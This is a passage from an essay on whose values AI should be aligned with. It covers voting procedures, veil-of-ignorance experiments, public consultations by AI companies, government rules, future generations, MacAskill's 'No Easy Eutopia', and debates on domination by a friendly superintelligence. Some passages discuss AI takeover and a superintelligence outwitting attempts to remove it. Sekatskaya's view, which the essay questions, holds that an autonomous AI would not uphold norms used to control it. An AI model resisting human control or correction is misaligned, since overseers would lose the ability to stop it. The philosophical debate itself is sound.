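Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. This method detected conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness in a real dataset that mixed ratings for the two. Developers could use it to find the questions that divide people, but they would still need to decide whose view should prevail.

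### Looking for a fair procedure

A large crowd may find the right answer even if its members often cannot. By a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, the majority of 101 people judging independently is right about 98 per cent of the time if each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance. Researchers can check whether people do better than chance when they judge a blurred photograph. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that nobody can check moral judgements in this way, because even supposed experts disagree about the basic principles.

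People can still have a reason to accept a decision they think is wrong. Someone whose party loses an election usually accepts the result because the vote was fair. Schuster and Kilov argue that current training methods give dissenters no such reason, since supplying data is not the same as voting. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) reply that these methods only put values into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the values. This distinction is fair in principle, but in practice the methods also partly determine which values are chosen, as the unplanned Borda count shows. A democratic decision about values would therefore have to cover the method too.

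In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles result from a process that treats everyone's claims fairly. They reject two popular alternatives, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give too little guidance when an AI affects many people and neither justifies the AI's conduct to those people.

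The main objection is that claims differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A pensioner who cannot afford heating seems to have a stronger claim than a worker who would have to give up a holiday. But people with different values will rank some claims differently, so the process needs a moral view about claims before it can start. Gabriel and Keeling could answer that people who disagree about an issue often agree on how to settle it. That is true of elections, though people also disagree about who may vote.

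Steingrüber and Baum add that a democratic process is needed to prevent illegitimate coercion only if the AI coerces people, and only if experts could not prevent the coercion in some other way. For example, an AI that sets people's pensions coerces them, but a chatbot they can easily stop using hardly does.

The veil of ignorance is one procedure that researchers have tested. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants expected to earn more money for a bigger harvest. Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields, or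 it could collect trees for the worst-off players. Some chose before they learned which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

Choosing behind the veil, before they knew their own position, made people more likely to favour the worst-off in four of the five studies, multiplying the odds by 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. The figures of 2.6 and 2.2 are the most reliable, because they come from the two large studies, with about 890 participants each. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would turn an even split into 72 per cent in favour of the worst-off. The researchers then gave people a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some of those who had favoured the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position.

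The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", alongside charts of the results, and found no significant effect. So the effect seems to depend partly on the wording. A larger objection is that the researchers chose which principles to offer. Earlier experiments found support for mixed principles, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total, but participants here could not choose one. The first three studies also recruited only UK residents, who played for a bonus of at most £1.50. People choosing principles for a real AI would know whether they were rich or poor, so they would have to imagine the ignorance that the experiment imposed.

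### Asking the public

AI companies have also tried asking people directly what rules AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting list. About half of the list's ideas matched those in Anthropic's own rules. The new model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's rules, and did about as well at mathematics and language.

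Participants agreed on the list partly because it left out the principles they disputed. They split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, for example, so the list included neither view. But the pension AI would face that choice every day. The exercise also had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

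OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on a more international group, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

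The 80 per cent figure probably overstates support for the rules. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The stronger objection is that OpenAI consulted the public but did not give it a vote. OpenAI chose the prompts, decided through internal review which changes to adopt, and did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It had reasons for keeping control, since people judging one answer at a time may not see risks such as large-scale political manipulation, but this left participants with no remedy if the company disagreed with them.

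### Who chooses now

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, call this the challenge of authority selection: who may legitimately choose an AI's values when not everyone can take part? At present, mostly AI companies choose.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, that dozens of employees have written parts of it, and that staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI accommodates pluralism by leaving many choices to users. Its models follow a chain of command that puts a few fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The company does not tell its models to pursue the good of humanity, because it would have to rule on a vast range of moral questions. For example, if someone asks for help starting a tobacco company, the model should write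 the business plan without demanding an ethical justification.

This approach respects the user's freedom, but it is also a moral position. Many of the people a tobacco company harms are not in the conversation, and some have not been born. Their interests count mainly where a fixed rule protects them. OpenAI also opposes letting only a few people control or benefit from AI, and it revises the Spec as it learns from use and public criticism.

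Anthropic gives its models more discretion. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, led the writing of the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Other employees contributed, and the company asked Claude models for comments. Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that people with many different worldviews could find reasonable, and to favour compromise and fair terms of coexistence where ethical traditions disagree. It tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It expects parts of the document to look mistaken later and plans to revise it.

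When the people in charge of Claude disagree about safety, the constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say. The company bases this on its responsibility for Claude under current laws and norms, not on any special wisdom of its own. This answer to the challenge of authority selection is candid but weak, because few of the people Claude affects have had any say in the matter. In the companies' defence, somebody has to write the rules, and publishing them lets outsiders find faults. Customers who dislike one company's rules can also switch to another company, as long as several remain.

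Governments have more authority to speak for the public, but they have their own aims. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

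In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It covers what the government buys, not what companies may offer the public, so it is much weaker than the Chinese rules. A later president could also withdraw it. Even so, companies that want federal contracts have a reason to satisfy officials' idea of neutrality, which many Americans do not share.

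### Whose opinions the models reflect

Published rules don't show whose opinions a finished model reflects. In a survey reported in 2025 by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans judged how 24 language models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans noticed this. People saw less slant when the researchers asked the models to be neutral, so a small change in a company's default instructions can change which side a model appears to take.

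In November 2025, Anthropic published a different kind of test, using 1,350 pairs of prompts requesting the same help for opposing political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. A Claude model did the grading, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can help both sides equally well and still sound left-leaning when asked a political question.

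Both tests concern American politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, asked models from several regions to describe political figures from around the world. Models from Chinese and Western companies tended to favour different people, and the same model could judge a person differently when asked in Chinese rather than English.

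It is not obvious whose opinions, if anyone's, a model should match. A model that matched the opinions of the American public exactly would misrepresent most of the world. Matching the whole world's opinions would mean adopting prejudices that many people hold. Even a perfect match would reflect only the opinions of people alive today.

### People who cannot be asked

One solution is to appoint delegates for future people. In the pension example, delegates for the next generation would probably rank the policies B, C, A, because under A their generation inherits the debt. Adding 10 of them to the original 100 voters would tie A and B under majority vote, and adding 11 would make B win. The result therefore depends on the number of seats, and there is no natural number to choose. Allocating seats in proportion to population would be absurd, because if 100 trillion more people are born, they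 would outnumber everyone alive today by more than 12,000 to one and win every vote.

A small experiment published in 2017 suggests that even one delegate can make a difference. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in Japan had groups of three choose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for later groups. Only 28 per cent of ordinary groups left more, compared with 60 per cent of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for those who came later. In politics, such delegates have sometimes had little power or been dropped. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament appointed a similar commissioner in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006.

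An AI acting as a delegate for future people could say with some confidence that people in 2150 will want clean air and a working state. It could only guess what religion they will follow or how much privacy they will give up for safety. The AI can raise future people's basic interests, but it cannot report values that nobody holds yet.

John Rawls tried to work out what each generation owes the next without guessing its wishes. His usual rule, to make the worst-off as well off as possible, fails between generations. If a generation with a living standard of 10 gave up 1, the next generation's standard might rise from 20 to 25. The rule forbids this because it would make the poorer generation poorer still, and the richer one could not send anything back. Rawls proposed a separate principle of just savings, under which each generation saves at the rate it would want all earlier generations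 to have followed. Once society can maintain just institutions, it need only preserve them.

Rawls's principle would rule out an AI that let courts and schools decay, or that left later generations too indebted to pay for them. But it sets only a minimum standard of justice. If AI made the present generation enormously rich, the principle would let that generation spend most of the surplus on itself once just institutions were secure. Later generations would have justice, but they might have far less of everything else than they could have had.

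A veil that also hides which generation people belong to works well for the pension, but much less well when a policy changes how many people will exist. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion future people with a well-being of 60 each, and another leads to 100 billion with a well-being of 50 each. Someone certain to be born would choose the first. Someone who might be any of the 100 billion possible people has only a one-in-ten chance of being born under the first policy. If never being born counts as zero, that person can expect a well-being of 6 from the first policy and 50 from the second.

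The designers of a veil of ignorance have to decide whether the choosers behind it include people who may never exist, which philosophers have disagreed about for decades. They must also decide what the choosers know about morality. Choosers who know their own values would reintroduce the values of people alive today, while those who don't would need some other basis for comparing a future devoted to worship with one devoted to scientific discovery.

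## Whether aligned values would lead to a very good future

People could agree on a fair way to choose an AI's values and still choose values that miss most of what the future could be worth. In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this would happen by default, because very good futures are a narrow target. They think a civilisation is unlikely to hit it unless some people try hard to work out what would be best and then pursue it.

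They compare futures with the "best feasible future", one at least as good as 99.99 per cent of the futures humanity might have. The threshold for a near-best future is 90 per cent of that value, and the threshold for a mostly-great one is 50 per cent. A civilisation could be far better than today's and still fall below both.

### A utopia with hidden mistakes

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" to test ordinary ideas of a good future. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can join any of a wide range of cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would be delighted if an aligned AI brought about this future for their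 descendants.

The two authors doubt that aligned values are enough for a very good future, because people often fail to notice grave wrongs around them. Even the victims of slavery and the subjugation of women often did not see these as wrong. People disagree about what the equivalents are today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, while others point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. If any such group is right, most people are tolerating an enormous wrong.

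Animals are another candidate. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Common-sense utopia excludes such suffering by definition, but an AI aligned with what shoppers buy today would not exclude it. The definition also makes Earth an untouched natural paradise, yet one reader of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) argued that most wild animals probably have bad lives. If so, people would have to choose between leaving nature alone and reducing the suffering in it.

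Digital beings raise harder questions. Nobody knows whether they are possible. If they are, owners might treat them as ordinary software and delete them when a task is done. This could be unjust even if the beings enjoyed their work, just as owning a contented slave is unjust. Giving digital beings full rights could also be a mistake. If a million digital voters doubled in number every year, they would outnumber ten billion humans within 14 years and could run society as they liked. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance would regard that as losing the future. The philosopher Peter Singer might disagree, since he reportedly said in an interview that he would side with invading aliens if they could be happier on Earth than humans.

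Population size also matters, and moral theories disagree sharply about how. *Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, describes a total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, and an average view. In the earlier choice between 10 billion people with a well-being of 60 and 100 billion with 50, the larger population is more than eight times better on the total view (5,000 billion against 600 billion), while on the average view the smaller one is better. On a third, "critical-level" view, a life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some level. If that level is 55, each of the 100 billion lives makes the world slightly worse, so it would be better if none of them existed.

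People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. The main accounts of well-being have similar practical implications today, because health and education help people to enjoy themselves, get what they want and form friendships. With enough technology, those implications would differ. A society could design beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or choices. It would waste most of the future if it refused to create them when pleasure is all that matters, or if it filled the universe with them when other things matter too.

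Even a small technical setting could do great harm. An AI that discounted benefits by 2 per cent for each year of delay would give a person's well-being a century from now only 13 per cent of the weight it gives the same well-being today. On most of these questions, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no safe option that every reasonable moral view would consider good.

### Multiplying instead of adding

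One mistake could remove much of the future's value because good things may depend on each other. If people are healthy, rich and free but in constant pain, their lives seem much worse than an average of those conditions would imply. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of factors, each scored from 0 to 1. Ten factors at 0.8 each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A mostly-great future would need about 0.93 on each of the ten, and a near-best one about 0.99. A single failure does even more damage. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02.

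This model shows how a future could look good and still lose most of its value. It is much weaker evidence that this would happen, because the result depends on how finely one divides the factors. Five factors at 0.8 multiply to 0.33. Splitting each into two that also score 0.8 lowers the product to 0.11, although nothing in the world has changed. Some goods can also make up for a shortage of others, as a great deal of science might in a society with little art.

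The factors may also succeed or fail together. If each of ten factors has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, all ten succeed about one time in 1,000 when they are independent, but half the time when they all depend on the same cause. A wise superintelligence could be such a cause, which helps the case for alignment, but so could a single ruler. MacAskill noticed this implication in his replies to readers and said he felt torn, since he shares the common preference for spreading power widely.

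### How far above utopia the ceiling is

A second argument for the narrow target is that, on some moral views, twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, with no upper limit. Forethought estimates that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. On these views, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Exactly how a civilisation used its resources would also matter, because the best experiences may be many times better than merely good ones.

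If value has a ceiling, a modest civilisation might get close to it, but whether this makes a very good future easier to reach depends on how goods and bads combine. Suppose goods can add at most 1 to the value of the future and bads can subtract at most 1, with a separate limit on each. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets goods halfway to their limit, then one star's worth of suffering gets bads halfway to theirs. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would therefore lose half the achievable value if one part in 10²² went wrong.

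The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the ceiling to what remains. Many futures are mostly great on this kind of view, so Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "easygoing". They reject it partly because of what it implies when goods and bads balance. On the easygoing view, a million galaxies of misery, offset exactly by other galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that whole future mostly great, which seems absurd. But a theory that makes a hundred billion wonderful lives nearly worthless by comparison is also hard to believe. Someone who trusts their judgment about those lives more than their judgment about the balanced galaxies could reasonably keep the easygoing view.

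### Survival compared with quality

If very good futures are rare, there may be more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring that humanity survives. MacAskill illustrates this with a rough calculation that multiplies the chance of survival by the quality of the future if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is 0.8 and quality is 0.1, guaranteeing survival adds 0.02, while perfecting quality adds 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising quality from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

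"Survival" here means avoiding both extinction and a takeover by AI with worthless goals. It therefore already includes much of what people hope alignment will achieve, and the low figure for quality describes the future that might follow survival.

The gain from perfect quality is larger whenever quality starts out lower than the chance of survival. The first three rows of the table below use MacAskill's inputs, and the last two assume a better default future or a lower chance of survival.

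| Survival | Quality | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. One reader replied that the longer people study AI alignment, the more pessimistic they become. Another answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that quality could matter more than survival even if the chance of extinction were 99 per cent, as long as some action could raise quality a hundredfold. The arithmetic is right, but a hundredfold increase is possible only if quality starts at 1 per cent or less of its maximum.

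Other readers questioned what survival is worth, since humanity could get through this century and die out in the next. MacAskill answers that later risks reduce the value of surviving now and the value of improving the future's quality in the same proportion. This works unless some action can make humanity permanently safe, and he thinks such an action would mostly involve wiser decisions and so look more like improving quality. Survival could also be bad, for example if people created vast numbers of suffering digital minds. He agrees, and counts this as a further reason to work on quality. But the calculation only measures the size of each problem. MacAskill considers it much less clear that anyone can improve the quality of the distant future, and calls this the strongest objection to his view.

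The figures for quality also depend on an unusual way of measuring value. A future is worth 10 per cent if it is as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, compares this gamble with a guaranteed common-sense utopia and admits that intuition strongly favours the utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition is mistaken. They do not say that anyone should take such gambles, since risking everyone's lives may be wrong even when the odds look good.

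Their example shows how much depends on this judgement. They suppose that common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling and 0.8 on two views with ceilings. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survival always leads to this utopia, then on the view with no ceiling, making the future as good as possible would add about 40,000 times as much value as guaranteeing survival. On the other two views, the gains would be equal. On an average of the three views, the utopia is worth about 0.53, and the first gain is 3.5 times the second.

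Even the averaging is open to dispute, because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the no-ceiling view's influence on everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd and prefer methods that give this view more influence. That is reasonable, but it means the factor of 36 mostly reflects a prior judgement about how much better the best future is than a merely wonderful one.

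### Doubts about a single scale

Some people think a free, rich and peaceful world is about as good as the future can get, because what matters is that people live the lives they want. One of MacAskill's readers argued that future people should judge their own world, since they will understand themselves better than anyone can today. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people could be content with far less than they might have had, especially if they could redesign their own preferences or their children's. This is a good reason to distrust engineered contentment. The satisfaction of free and well-informed people is better evidence that a world is good, but it doesn't show whether life is good for animals or for digital workers whom nobody asks.

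Person-affecting views are a more direct objection to the argument from scale. On these views, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If a civilisation leaves distant galaxies empty, it is worse for nobody, because the people who might have lived there never exist. A modest utopia could then be nearly as good as a vast one.

But strict versions of this view also make it hard to wrong future generations at all. A policy that changes when couples meet and have children changes who is born. Suppose the people born in 2150 under a wasteful policy have lives worth living, and different people would have been born under a thrifty one. Then the waste is not worse for anyone, although it leaves the world poorer. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. So a good future is easier to reach under a strict person-affecting view partly because most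 of the complaints that later generations could have don't count.

MacAskill has become dissatisfied with the total view. In April 2026, Forethought's *The Saturation View* set out a new theory that he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If only total well-being counts, the best future contains endless copies of whichever life produces the most well-being from the fewest resources. MacAskill finds this monotony repellent. On his new theory, each near-copy of an existing experience adds less value than the one before, so a varied future is better and total value has an upper limit. Because of that limit, a tiny chance of an even larger future can't outweigh a guaranteed utopia. One reader objected that a trivial pleasure nobody had felt before could then outweigh blissful lives of a familiar kind. The theory also may not make the target much wider, because even a varied world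 of humans might leave out most of the experiences that other kinds of mind could have.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to calculating which future is best. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people discover good ways of living through "experiments in living", and on Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can know today what people will only learn tomorrow. On this account, variety matters because it lets people find out what is worth caring about, and a theorist who scores futures in advance leaves that process out.

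This criticism weakens the percentages most. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that people can rank any two uncertain futures, which they acknowledge is a very substantial assumption. If Isaiah Berlin was right that some values have no common measure, there may be no fact about whether a future achieves 50 per cent of the best feasible value. But Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others. A world that relies on mistreated digital servants is worse than a similar world without them, even if no one can say by how much. The possible mistakes on the list therefore remain a problem even for people who reject the percentages.

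### Whether people would come to agree

Even if only a few possible futures are very good, reaching one may not be hard if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but airliners are common because engineers aim to build them. Later generations might likewise reach a very good future if their moral views converged, meaning that people who started with different views came to agree, after reflection, on what such a future is.

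Over the past few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women more rights, which is some reason for optimism. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally see any trend towards them as progress. What caused these changes may also not last. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did better economically, an advantage they could lose once AI does the work. People who suffered discrimination also won many of their rights by organising, protesting and striking. Chickens cannot do this, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

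Existing agreement may not last either. People with different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. They may disagree much more once they have plenty of both and must decide what to do with them. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in different directions will still be close after ten metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

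Advice from a superintelligent AI could help, because many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The AI could settle the facts, expose errors in reasoning and show people what they might think after a million years of reflection.

People might not act on what an aligned AI told them. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people could choose their AI advisers the same way. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after enough reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead. They will probably still buy the present. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away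 about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income.

The essay's main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If it is correct, a superintelligence might discover these truths, but they could seem as alien to people now as online privacy would have seemed to a Sumerian priest. Some realists hold that believing a moral claim automatically motivates a person to act on it. In that case, people may prefer not to learn claims that would lead them to make large sacrifices. Other realists think a person can believe a moral claim without being motivated to act on it. In that case, people may learn the truth and ignore it, like someone who agrees that they should give more to charity but never does.

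Anti-realism denies that there are such truths. On a common version, what is right for each person is whatever they would want after ideal reflection. But people start from different intuitions and would reflect in different ways, so they might not reach the same answer. Even two people who became utilitarians and cared only about happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Small differences would matter because the target is so narrow. If the target were wider, rough agreement about happiness, freedom and fair treatment could be enough, so the anti-realist half of the dilemma is only as strong as the earlier argument about fussy moral views.

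A hopeful moral realist could reply that people's reluctance to act on the moral truth would matter less if a superintelligence discovered it and acted on it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers such "natural alignment" possible but argues that it fails if people keep AI under forced control, because an autonomous agent won't uphold norms that people use to suppress it. This argument depends on the disputed claim that AI systems are, or will become, agents in this sense. A simpler difficulty is that people who found the moral truth alien would have strong reason to stop an AI that acted on it, and a corrigible AI would let them. They would also have no easy way to tell such an AI from one that was badly mistaken.

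A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* proposed a more practical solution: solve alignment, make sure well-intentioned people control the AI, and let them work out the rest later. MacAskill replied that the questions still matter now, but admitted that it is unclear how much progress anyone can make on them. His own goal is close to the reader's. He wants society to reach "viatopia", his word for a state from which people can still find and reach very good futures. Both plans would fail if the important decisions were locked in before people had reflected on them.

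### Trade between moral views

People who never agree might still all get most of what they want through moral trade, in which each side gets more of what it thinks is good. For example, someone who hates litter might start recycling if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops dropping litter.

The possible gains are much larger when one group cares about scale and another does not. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group holds the total view and wants as much well-being as possible. Forethought imagines the majority turning the Milky Way into its utopia and the minority taking every other galaxy humanity can reach. The minority would get nearly everything it wants while the majority gave up almost nothing it values. Some groups could also share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings who have both.

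Trade works much less well when several groups want every galaxy for different purposes. If ten groups have equal shares and none values what the others do, each achieves only about a tenth of what it considers possible. Superintelligent advice and great wealth could make such ambitions more common. For trade to lead to a very good future, someone with power must also hold the right view, and the majority must not ban what the minority values.

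Animals and digital beings would depend on others to bargain for them. A minority who cared about digital minds could pay the owners to treat them well, which might prevent a great deal of suffering cheaply. But if those minds have a right not to be mistreated, it seems unjust to make their protectors pay for it, and doing so rewards the owners for being willing to mistreat them.

It also invites threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob must then either give up the resources or risk her carrying out the threat. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they care about more victims and may be less willing to make threats themselves.

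Even rare threats could undo the gains from trade if suffering counts for more than happiness. Suppose trade would achieve 90 per cent of the best feasible value, and a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 50 times as much harm as the same unit could do good. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources carrying out threats, the future's value would fall to 40 per cent of the best feasible, and at 2 per cent the future would be worse than extinction. Nobody knows how common such threats would be. A strong legal system might prevent them, though Forethought doubts that every group would agree to one. There is little public research on such threats, partly because writing about them could make them more likely.

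### MacAskill's estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought that, if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the case for convergence and trade. Forethought reports that he lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent, after examining the arguments more closely.

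MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, averaged over many possible futures. An average of 7 per cent could mean a 7 per cent chance of a best feasible future and almost no value otherwise. It could also mean a guaranteed future worth 7 per cent as much as the best feasible one, which might still be far better than any society that has ever existed. Someone who cares mainly that later generations live free and happy lives could accept the figure and still be fairly optimistic.

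MacAskill's estimate is far below Nate Soares's near-certainty, but Soares supposed that a superintelligence would pursue what people would ideally want. MacAskill assumes only survival, which leaves open what values powerful people and their AI systems would follow. He also doubts that different people would ideally want the same thing. If he is right, someone would still have to decide whose ideal the AI should pursue.

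## Whether people would keep their dignity under benevolent AI

Even if someone chose an excellent ideal and a superintelligent AI pursued it faithfully, people could still lack dignity. They would be safe, healthy and treated kindly, but they might have no standing to make claims on anyone. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers ever got control, people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and with luck might be kept as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that he would welcome life as the family pet.

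### The argument from domination

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that nobody should welcome friendly AI. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that a person is free only if they are not dominated. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used or is used kindly. A rider may let a horse wander wherever it likes, but the horse is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment.

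Pettit gives three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Sparrow's argument then runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Freedom is the absence of domination, so people who want to be free should not want anything to dominate them.
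3. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices at will, so it would dominate them.
4. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. One could object that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's good, but Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. One could also object that an AI could ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this but thinks listening is not enough, because a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. If an AI consulted every pensioner in the country before changing their pensions, and went ahead even though they all objected, they could do nothing, because a superintelligence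 could outwit any attempt to remove it.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to try to please it, as dogs do their owners. This prediction is weaker than the rest of his argument. People flatter a boss because the boss might turn on them, and if they were certain of an AI's kindness, they would have no reason to flatter it.

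Someone can also reject Pettit's republican account of freedom. On the rival "negative" account, people lose freedom only when somebody actually prevents them from doing what they want, so an AI that left them alone would not make them less free. The republican account explains better why an employee whose boss could sack her on a whim seems unfree even if the boss never does. But part of what is bad about her position is the risk. If there were no risk, all that would remain is her dependence on someone else's goodwill. The two accounts differ on whether that dependence is bad in itself, and Sparrow's argument works only if it is very bad.

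### Which premise the reply defeats

In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the AI's place. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, is more powerful than any AI, and nobody could overthrow him. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck finds no difference between God and the AI that would exempt God from the argument. God's goodness doesn't remove his power to interfere, and routinely consulting people first wouldn't either.

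Luck therefore grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he rejects the first premise, at least as an unlimited claim. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by endless luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that has advanced AI or is close to building it. If the AI cannot act against human interests, humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life; if it can, it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second outcome is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while a good guardian is still able to stop them when it should. Parents have a similar power over their children, and few people want to abolish it.

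This reply refutes Sparrow's conclusion that a friendly superintelligence must be a disaster, because freedom is one good among several and people might reasonably give up some of it to prevent an atrocity. But the reply does not refute the third premise, so people under such an AI would still be unfree.

The alien example also supports a weaker conclusion than Luck draws from it. Aliens have a claim to be free of domination too, so a republican already has a reason to stop the attack. An AI could prevent such attacks by enforcing one published rule against them, without any general power over human choices. Luck acknowledges that the comparison with parents is limited because adults are not vulnerable in the way that children are. Parents' power also normally ends when the child grows up, whereas a superintelligence's might never end.

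An AI differs from God in two further ways. Its goodness depends on how well its makers trained it, whereas God is good by definition. And a few companies and governments may decide for everyone else whether to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody decides whether God exists. Luck himself isn't confident that an AI would be the right kind of guardian.

### Off switches and laws

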